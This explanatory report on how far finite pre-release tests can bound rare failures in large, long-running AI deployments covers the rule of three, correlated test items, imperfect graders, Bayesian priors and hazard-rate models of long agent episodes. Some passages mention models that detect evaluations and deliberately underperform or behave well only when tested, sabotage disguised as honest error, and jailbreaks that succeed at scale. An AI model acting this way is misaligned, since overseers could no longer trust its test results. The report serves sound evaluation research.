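# Rare failures in large and long AI deployments, and what tests can show about them

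## Test size, deployment volume and episode length

Before a company releases an AI model, it tests the model on a limited set of tasks. After release, people use the model on far more tasks than any test covers, and increasingly for jobs that take hours. A model can therefore pass every test and still fail in use, either because the failure is too rare to appear in a few thousand trials or because it takes longer to develop than any trial lasted.

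Such a test is called an evaluation. Someone gives the model prepared questions or tasks, then records and grades its answers and actions. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model can repair a faulty program. Others look for behavior that the developer wants to rule out. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a research summary from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, mentions giving out information about deadly weapons and sabotaging human monitoring. Companies rely on the results when they decide whether to release a model, so it matters how reliable a clean result is.

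### Episodes, steps and failure rates

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. A step is one action or response by the model. An episode is one complete run of a task or conversation, from the first input to the last action. When a chatbot answers a single question, the episode has one step, while an agent that rewrites a large program may take thousands. A model's deployment volume is the number of episodes it goes through in real use, or the number of hours it operates.

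The failure rate is the probability that an episode contains a given failure. It is specific to one defined failure and one mix of tasks, so the same model can have a high rate of arithmetic errors and a very low rate of wrongly deleting files. Some authors give rates per step or per hour instead, which makes the numbers look much smaller.

Most faults of AI models are common and do fairly little harm, and ordinary testing works well for them. For illustration, if 5% of episodes contain a factual error, a test of 400 episodes will find about 20 of them. That is enough to estimate the rate at between 3% and 7%, and the developer can then judge whether the product is good enough to sell.

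Other failures do their damage the first time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes high-stakes risks "where even a single failure can be catastrophic", and its running example is a model that gives working instructions for making chlorine gas. Agents can also take actions that cannot be undone. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model), Anthropic found that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Its example, an email to a customer, is mild, but the company notes that a single error among the riskier actions can have significant consequences. The model's average quality hardly matters for failures of this sort. A developer needs to know whether they will happen at all and, if so, how often.

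### The gap in number

According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the company's developer conference in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026). In October, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. If each ChatGPT user held one conversation a week, there would be 1.2 billion episodes a week, 120,000 times as many as in a test of 10,000.

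User counts leave out traffic from other companies' software, which reaches the models through a programming interface (API). Developers measure this traffic in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to Altman, OpenAI's API handled 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 and 6 billion in October 2025 (Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). OpenAI reported more than 15 billion a minute during 2026. Rijo reports that Google's model APIs had reached nearly 32 billion a minute by October 2026, 40% more than three months earlier. For China as a whole, *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (Global Times, 2026) cites official monitoring data for March, and its headline figure equals about 97 billion tokens a minute.

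Token counts do not convert neatly into episode counts, because a short answer may take a few hundred tokens and an agent's working day many millions. But a rough calculation shows that a test of 10,000 episodes is tiny compared with Google's API traffic. If the average episode took 10,000 tokens, that traffic would amount to 3.2 million episodes a minute, and the test would equal about a fifth of a second of use. If the average were a million tokens, the test would equal 19 seconds.

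Even the developers may not know the number of episodes. Anthropic writes that it cannot reliably group requests to its public API into sessions of one agent, because it cannot see how its customers have built their systems. It can count tool calls there, but not episodes.

Agents inside the AI companies are another large deployment, which outsiders seldom see. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. Taken at face value, 30,000 agents at once means 30,000 hours of operation every hour. A test of 1,000 hour-long episodes, which would be a large test for agents, equals two minutes of operation on that platform.

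### The gap in length

How long an AI system works is separate from how hard its task is, and the best-known figures measure difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, that the model completes half the time. The original suite combined three sets of tasks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, they ranged from 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress given a full 8 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's later finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. That figure is also in human time, so a model may finish a 16-hour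 task much sooner or take longer.

In a study of Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic measured how long turns last in practice. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, has a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall had to do with the user base doubling between January and mid-February, and with people returning from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

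Anthropic warns against comparing these turn durations with METR's much longer estimate of nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same period. METR measures what a model can do with no human involved and no real consequences, and it measures task length by how long a human would take. The turn durations are elapsed time in sessions where Claude pauses to ask questions and users interrupt. A turn is also shorter than an episode, because a session may include many turns and the agent carries over what it has read and done from one to the next. Turn durations are therefore a fair guide to how long an agent runs unattended, but not to how long an episode lasts.

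A large deployment produces many unusually long turns, even if they are only one in a thousand. If a product handled 10 million turns a day (an invented figure), 10,000 of them would run past the 99.9th percentile, which is more than the total number of episodes in most evaluations. Individual users also spend a lot of time with these tools. In a later study by Anthropic, which covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week with the tool.

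Some newer products run for even longer episodes. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", assistants that stay on around the clock. Each has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working while its user is away, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a Chinese round-up of the launch. It is hard to say when an episode ends for this kind of agent, so hours of operation are a more natural unit.

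A longer episode has more steps, and each step is a chance to fail. Some failures also take time to appear. An agent may run out of room for its earlier instructions on the second day, come across a password in the fortieth file it opens, or build for hours on a small mistake it made at the start. If a failure can only arise after ten hours, a test made of one-hour episodes will never contain it, however many the tester runs. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far, may also rise or fall during an episode, so a tester cannot assume that the tenth hour is about as dangerous as the first.

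Occasional human checks should help catch errors before they grow, but supervision seems to be less common on harder tasks. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of API tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex tasks, and it regards these estimates as upper bounds. Anthropic says this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

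### Two formulas

Write p for the failure rate and N for the number of episodes. The expected number of failures is

Np,

the average count over many deployments of the same size. The chance of at least one failure takes one more line. An episode passes without the failure with probability 1 − p; if the episodes are independent, all N of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N; so the chance that at least one fails is

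1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is small, this is approximately 1 − e^(−Np), so the product Np determines the answer to both questions. If Np is far below 1, the failure will probably not appear, and the chance that it does is about Np. If Np is well above 1, the failure is almost certain to appear.

Take a failure that occurs in one episode in a million. The table gives illustrative calculations, not measurements.

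| Episodes (N) | Expected failures (Np) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

A test of 10,000 episodes has a 1% chance of containing this failure. In the other 99% of cases, the tester sees no failures and releases the model, and a billion uses then produce about 1,000 failures, even if nobody made a mistake. Anthropic describes the same problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A technique may look entirely ineffective after thousands of attempts in an evaluation and still work after a million attempts in real use.

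The formulas also apply within an episode, with steps in place of episodes. If each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, an episode of 10 steps has a 0.01% chance of failing and an episode of 1,000 steps has a chance of about 1%. A per-step rate therefore isn't enough to estimate an episode's risk without the number of steps the agent will take. The calculation also treats every step as equally risky, which is a strong assumption for long episodes.

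Real episodes are not all alike, either. Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability p_i of producing the bad behaviour, and the chance of at least one failure becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N),

which reduces to the simpler formula when all the probabilities are equal. Independence can fail too. When a working jailbreak spreads on the internet, thousands of people try it in the same week, and a fault in shared software can trip every agent on a platform at once. The expected number Np survives this, because averages add up whether or not the events are connected. The chance of at least one failure does not: for the same average rate, failures that come in clusters leave more deployments with none at all and hit the remaining ones harder.

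Both formulas also assume that the test and the deployment draw on the same mix of episodes, which is often untrue. Jones and colleagues call this mismatch distribution shift and separate it from the problem of scale. They point out that scale alone can make an evaluation miss a failure, even if the test queries are a perfect sample of the real ones. Anthropic similarly concludes that tests before release cannot fully capture how much an agent does on its own, which depends on the model, the user and the product together.

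The worked example gave p, but a tester doesn't know p and has only n fairly short episodes without a failure. By the rule of three, a standard result, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n for episodes like those in the test. Deployment involves far more than n episodes, and some last much longer than the tested ones. What can the tester conclude about such a deployment from a small test of short episodes?

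## What a test without failures proves

By the rule of three, a deployment thousands of times larger than the test could still have a great many failures even if the test recorded none. The rule also depends on assumptions about how the tester chose and graded the episodes, and AI tests often violate them.

### Deriving the rule of three

A test of n independent episodes comes out clean with probability (1 − p)^n, which is small when the failure rate p is high. The tester can therefore ask how high p would have to be for a clean test to happen only 5% of the time:

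(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms turns this into n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 2.996 and

p ≈ 3/n.

The exact answer is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n once n is above a hundred. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the 3/n rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts written to draw harmful answers from a model. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of the 520, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is at most 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

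The table shows illustrative calculations for larger and smaller tests. The last column multiplies the bound by a billion episodes.

| Clean episodes (n) | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a billion uses, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% (1 in 34) | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.30% (1 in 334) | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.030% (1 in 3,339) | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% (1 in 33,381) | 30,000 |
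| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% (1 in 333,809) | 3,000 |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the true number of failures may be zero. But 1,000 clean episodes alone can't rule out 3 million failures. After n clean test episodes, the limit for a deployment of N episodes is 3N/n, so a test has to be three times as large as the deployment to bring the limit down to one expected failure.

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra episodes than showing a lower failure rate. Going from 95% to 99% confidence changes the 3 to 4.6, so the tester needs about 50% more episodes. To show a failure rate ten times lower, the tester needs ten times as many.

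The "95%" describes the test. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the test would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time. The "95%" does not mean that the true rate is 95% likely to be below the bound. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the two statements have radically different meanings, although people make decisions on both. The second statement requires some view of the failure rate from before the test.

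### When the test finds one or two failures

The rule can be adapted for tests with a few failures. Instead of 3, the tester uses 4.74 after one failure, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three. Each number is the average failure count at which a test would have a 5% chance of producing that many failures or fewer. One failure in 1,000 episodes gives an upper bound of 0.47% on the failure rate, and two give 0.63%.

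A test with one failure can still support the same 0.3% bound, but it needs about 1,580 episodes rather than 1,000. The tester has to choose that number in advance, because adding episodes until the result looks good enough lowers the real confidence below 95%.

The arithmetic assumes that all the test data come from one system, but a developer who finds a serious failure will usually try to fix it, which changes the system. Zhao and colleagues raise this problem for self-driving cars, where a redesign after a fatal accident could make the earlier data obsolete. Similarly, a retrained model's earlier failure-free episodes count only as far as the developer can argue that the retraining changed nothing else.

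### Related episodes count for less

Few testers write a thousand separate situations. They write some dozens and run each one many times, or produce variants from a template, and variants of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of episodes per scenario and ρ is the correlation between episodes of the same scenario. A ρ of 0 means that they are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that they always come out alike. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would carry the same information.

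Suppose a test has 1,000 episodes from 50 scenarios, each run 20 times, with a within-scenario correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 episodes give as much information as about 95 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3.1%.

That 95 is a rough figure. Kaur cautions that the formula concerns variances and that putting its result into the rule of three is only a first approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between scenarios, is sounder. For the invented test above, it gives a bound of about 1.7%, as if there had been 180 independent episodes. That is about twice the rough figure, but both are far below 1,000. By either method, repeating scenarios is a poor substitute for adding new ones. A million episodes on the same 50 scenarios would count as about 100 independent episodes by the rough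 formula and about 520 by the beta-binomial model.

Developers seldom publish enough for a reader to make the correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 test prompts and reported that four prompts had produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. That puts the failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users need the failure rate per answer, which a reader can't calculate because the card doesn't give the number of bad answers among the 1,640. According to the card, one of the four prompts produced bad answers in about half of its samples, so answers to the same prompt were clearly related.

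Engineers who certify safety-critical software face the same problem. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako (2022) finds that ignoring even a very slight correlation between test results can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims about reliability.

### Failures that the grader misses

A test counts as clean when the grader has recorded no failures, and graders make mistakes. If the grader recognises a share d of real failures (the detection rate), recorded failures occur at a rate of dp. The clean test limits dp to 3/n, so the limit on p itself is

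3/(nd).

If a grader detects a fraction d of failures, n clean episodes count as only nd. With a grader that detects half of all failures, 1,000 clean episodes count as 500 and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. If the grader detects only a tenth, they count as 100 and the bound is 3%. This reduction multiplies with the one from repeating scenarios. The 1,000 episodes from 50 scenarios count as about 95, and a grader that detects 80% of failures reduces that to about 76. The bound is then 3.9%, about 13 times the nominal 0.3%.

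This assumes that the grader misses failures at random. It may instead miss one kind every time, such as sabotage that looks like an honest programming error. For that kind, d is zero, and no number of clean episodes sets an upper limit on how often it happens.

Testers can measure d with a positive control, a model they know has the fault. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report how often their tests catch them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, describes two ways to show that an alignment test would catch a misaligned model. A tester can check whether the model is capable of fooling the test, or plant misbehaviour in similar models and see whether the test finds it. Redwood argues that current evidence of both kinds is weak.

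Testing a grader with planted failures has a sampling problem too. A grader that catches all 20 planted failures could still miss up to 14% of failures like them, by the same calculation as before. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than those that arise on their own.

### Inputs and conditions outside the test

Distribution shift, a mismatch between the episodes in a test and those in real use, can make the rule of three invalid. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a test without failures sets no limit on the failure rate in use.

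Suppose that 1% of real use consists of requests in a language that the test left out. A million test episodes without a failure would seem to show that a billion uses will produce at most about 3,000 failures. But if the model fails on every request in the missing language, there will be 10 million.

One simple linking assumption is that no kind of episode is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most ten times the test's bound, so 1,000 clean episodes would limit it to 3%. The factor of ten is hard to defend, because users keep finding new things to do with a model. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski give a general theory of when a limited set of tests can support a claim about several environments at once. The number of tests required depends on a statistical measure of how much the environments differ.

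Some well-known benchmarks differ greatly from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench (another set of harmful requests, with 400 prompts) with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. A gap is expected, because the benchmarks' designers set out to imitate attackers. Kaur acknowledges that they may have done this well, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check the benchmarks against.

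A test can also be harsher than use. If attacks are ten times as common in the test as in use, a clean result is stronger evidence than the plain formula suggests, at least for the attacks that the test covers. It is no evidence against failures that ordinary users run into, or against attacks not yet invented. Kaur cites published attacks that get past a model's refusals by rephrasing the request in the past tense, another language or a code. A model that has learned to refuse one wording may pass every test that uses it and still comply with the same request in another form.

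Clean one-hour episodes also set no limit on how often failures occur in the tenth hour. The most troublesome mismatch, though, arises when a model can tell it is being tested. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test episodes and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do in real use. Only the other 100 of its 1,000 clean episodes then provide any information about real use, so the bound is 3%. If the model recognises every test episode, the test proves nothing about its behaviour in use, and running more episodes of the same kind would not help.

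### Predicting the next episodes

A developer about to release a model after n clean test episodes may care more about the chance that the next m episodes will also be clean than about the failure rate. Bayesian statistics can be used to calculate this chance, given a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test.

The simplest prior is uniform and treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n clean episodes, Bayes' theorem turns it into a distribution with density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, concentrated near zero. At any given p, the next m episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)^m. Averaging that over the distribution gives

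∫₀¹ (1 − p)^m (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half, so after 10,000 clean test episodes, there is only an even chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean. A developer who wants a 95% chance of no failures can forecast only the next 526 episodes. For the next billion, the chance of no failures is about 1 in 100,000.

The software engineers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, writing in 1993 about computers that control aircraft and nuclear plants, argued that a system that has run for some time without failing has roughly an even chance of running as long again, if the assessor knows nothing else about it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) says the main lesson of that early work is that some systems need to be so reliable that showing it through failure-free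 testing alone would take an infeasible amount of time. Littlewood and Strigini had in mind conventional software, whose designers could inspect and partly verify the code. The limits of testing matter more for a model whose workings nobody can check in that way.

The uniform prior is quite pessimistic, even though it looks neutral. It gives a failure rate below one in a million a prior probability of just one in a million. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near zero, which raises the chance that the next n episodes are clean from 50% to 71%. The test can't show which prior is right. The data soon outweigh the prior when a test contains many failures, but after a clean test the prior still has a large effect on the result. Zhao and colleagues (2020) warn that a mathematically convenient prior can bring in assumptions that the assessor never meant to make, and that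 with zero failures the conclusion will be very sensitive to them.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strigini, Zhao and their colleagues have developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor supplies only a few claims about the prior distribution instead of the full distribution. The method then searches all the priors that fit those claims and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

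The 2019 version for self-driving cars needs three claims. The first is an engineering goal ε, a failure rate that the designers aimed for. The second is the assessor's confidence θ, before road testing, that the car meets the goal. The third is a floor below which the failure rate cannot lie, because a tyre can always burst. With no failures in the test, the floor drops out of the calculation. The least favourable prior then has two points: it puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the remaining 1 − θ just above the bound b that the assessor wants to claim. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most b is

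θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Zhao and colleagues compare this with an earlier study by the RAND Corporation. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a self-driving car needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million, more than RAND's figure.

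A developer can apply the same formula to an AI model. The illustrative figures below assume that the developer wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million, and has an engineering goal of one in 100 million.

| Confidence before the test that the model meets the goal | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | none |

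The bottom row shows the main objection to the method. An assessor who starts out 95% sure already has the required confidence, so the test isn't needed for the decision. Even for an assessor who starts at 90%, most of the final confidence comes from the prior, since the test only raises it from 90% to 95%.

Defenders can reply that the method at least makes the contested part explicit. People can argue about whether 90% is justified more easily than about the shape of a whole curve. No amount of clean testing will justify a bound lower than the engineering goal, since the assessor has claimed nothing about lower rates. The method can also be much stricter than the classical calculation once failures appear. In a scenario with 43 deaths, it required about 79 billion miles, while the RAND calculation required 5 billion.

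The 90% still has to be justified. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that stops the vehicle, does not rely on machine learning, and can be verified by ordinary methods. The 2020 article adds the track record of similar systems, meaning how many of those that passed similar checks later turned out to be free of safety faults. An AI agent could have a similar subsystem for a few failures, such as a conventional program that blocks it from deleting files, but it is harder to see what would block harmful advice in free text. Zhao and colleagues say that justifying strong enough prior beliefs for self-driving cars "remains an unsolved problem", and it seems even harder for language models.

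Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that being conservative "is relative, not absolute", because different questions have different worst cases. They solve the forecasting problem from the previous section, the chance that the next m uses are clean, without a full prior. If an assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100 million and then sees a million clean episodes, the chance that the next million are also clean is about 96% in the worst case, compared with 50% under the uniform prior.

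The remaining 10% of belief now sits at a failure rate of about 0.7 in a million. At that rate, the model could have passed the test by luck and still fail soon afterwards. In the car example, the 10% sat just above the bound. An assessor who reuses a prior that was cautious for one question can therefore be overoptimistic about another, as Zhao and colleagues also illustrated in 2020. Salako and Muhammad's calculation also assumes that uses are independent, and they note earlier results in which small departures from independence changed the answer considerably.

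### How far a clean test should change a belief

Someone with a particular failure rate in mind can ask how strongly a clean test counts against it. Compare two possibilities: the model never fails in this way, or it fails at rate p. A clean test is certain in the first case and has probability (1 − p)^n in the second. It therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first by

(1 − p)^−n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the odds that a system never fails, rather than failing 1% of the time, rise by a factor of about 23,000. Someone who had thought the 1% rate a thousand times more likely than no failures at all would now think it 23 times less likely. For a rate of one in a thousand, the factor is only 2.7. For one in a million, it is 1.001, so someone who began 50% confident that the system never fails would move to 50.02%.

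Kaur uses the same ratio to define an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk on a fixed testing budget. Rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise it. Kaur compares the elevated rate with a rate half as high because safety reports often claim a reduction of that size. These rates are harder to tell apart than the ones above. With AdvBench's 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is weak evidence against that rate.

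The number of clean trials needed to cut those odds to a fraction τ is about

−ln τ / [p(1 − r)],

where p is the elevated rate and r is the ratio of the acceptable rate to it. Kaur derives τ from the costs of a mistake. A regulator who starts at even odds, and who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as costly as an unnecessary delay, needs the odds to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. With a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The paper does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is in fact that rare.

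Kaur then applied these calculations to eight widely used evaluation suites, the largest with 2,100 items. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to do this, but none is large enough if the rate is 0.1%. A model with that lower rate would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time, and StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. Detecting a difference between two models is even harder. If one model fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, every suite has less than a 60% chance of detecting the difference.

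Kaur's audit used only the size of each of the eight suites and assumed the failure rates. It did not account for differences in content, though one suite, XSTest, measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore shows what any test of that size could establish at best, but not whether the prompts are good. It is still useful because developers often leave out even the basic numbers. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result with an exact count of both failures and trials, and none with the information needed to correct for related prompts.

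The paper also argues that benchmarks deserve more credit than critics give them, because a clean result can outweigh a single observed failure. With 520 prompts, it does so once the elevated rate exceeds about 0.13%. But above about 0.27%, a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate, since a model with the elevated rate would probably have failed more often. At 1%, where Kaur's headline comparison favours the clean result by a factor of 1.4, both results are therefore evidence for the lower rate. A single failure counts against the model and is still outweighed by a clean result only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

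Kaur's more practical suggestion is to make each trial more informative. Suppose an expert attacker succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by that attacker is as informative as 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark at a failure rate of 0.1%. These success rates are invented, and an attacker who breaks acceptable models 85% of the time would provide far weaker evidence. A campaign also counts as only one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker bases each prompt on the last answer. It is a good test of whether someone can provoke a failure, but it gives much less information about how often the failure will happen unprovoked among a billion ordinary users.

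### Claims that a capability is absent

Developers and regulators often want to conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous at all. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a threshold p₀, runs n independent trials, counts the successes (trials in which the model did the dangerous thing), and tests whether the true success rate is below p₀. If there are no successes, the rule of three applies, and the evaluator needs about 3/p₀ trials to conclude that the rate is below the threshold.

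The sequential version of the test checks the evidence after every trial and stops as soon as it is strong enough in either direction. According to the paper, it gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It can't shorten the minimum clean run, though. Any rule for concluding that the rate is below p₀ after many fewer than 3/p₀ clean trials would be wrong more than 5% of the time for a model exactly at the threshold. The saving has to come from larger tests, which can still reach a conclusion despite an occasional success.

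The paper also covers evaluations of many capabilities. If an evaluator tests 20 and allows a 5% chance of error on each, the chance of at least one false all-clear can be much higher than 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 20 capabilities, which raises the multiplier from 3 to about 6. For a threshold of one in a thousand, each capability then needs about 6,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version of the Simes correction, which is usually less strict.

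No finite number of trials can show that a success rate is exactly zero, so a claim that a model "cannot" do something has to include a threshold. An evaluator who makes that claim after 300 unsuccessful attempts has shown, at best, that the model succeeds in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of that kind. A reanalysis of published data found that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

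## How the chance of failure grows over a long episode

The bounds in the last section hold only for episodes as long as those tested. To estimate the risk in longer episodes, a tester needs some idea of how risk builds up while an agent works.

The simplest assumption is that every step carries the same small risk and that one failure ruins the episode. If each step fails 0.1% of the time, an episode of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of containing a failure, and an episode of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each step fails 1% of the time, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

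The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s, when it gets each step right with probability p, as

ln s / ln p.

For s = 50%, this gives a task length of 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. A short test would show a gain of less than one percentage point, but the model could handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

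Real agents may break both parts of the assumption. The risk can change from step to step, and an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and repair it.

### Hazard rates and survival curves

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. It lets the risk vary over time. Write λ_t for the hazard rate at step t, the chance of failing at that step given no failure so far. The survival curve S(N) is the chance of getting through N steps without a failure:

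S(N) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_N).

In continuous time, the hazard added up from the start to time t is the cumulative hazard H(t), and the survival curve is

S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

With a constant hazard rate, the cumulative hazard H(t) grows in proportion to time. It grows more slowly if the hazard rate falls during the episode, and faster if the rate rises. A one-hour test provides information about H(1), but a claim about H(100) also requires knowing how H(t) grows between hours 1 and 100.

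The best way to find how the chance of failure grows over an episode would be to watch many long episodes and record when each one failed. The best-known analyses instead use METR's results on tasks of different lengths. METR (2026) describes about 230 tasks. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail. Treating these results as survival data means counting a pass on a two-hour task as surviving for two hours of human working time.

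### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then declines exponentially with the length of the task:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50),

where T50 is the 50% time horizon. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compared T50 to the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

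Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That ratio is 0.25 rather than the predicted 0.32, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

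He judged that the exponential curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's curve, which has one more adjustable parameter, but he did not run a formal comparison. He also noticed that humans did not fit the pattern. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would put their success rate at 12 hours near 6%, but it was above 20%.

### The Weibull analysis and Ord's retraction

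In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool of survival analysis. It adds a shape parameter k to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task gets longer, and if it is above 1, the hazard rises. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model he tested, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. For humans, k was about 0.37.

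In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, Ord accepted that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He put its typical value for AI agents at about 0.6. He did not consider the new curve's better fit decisive, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

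The change makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon. In March 2026, METR estimated this horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, so the example calculations below use 12 hours.

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | half a second |
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 34 minutes |
| Success rate on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
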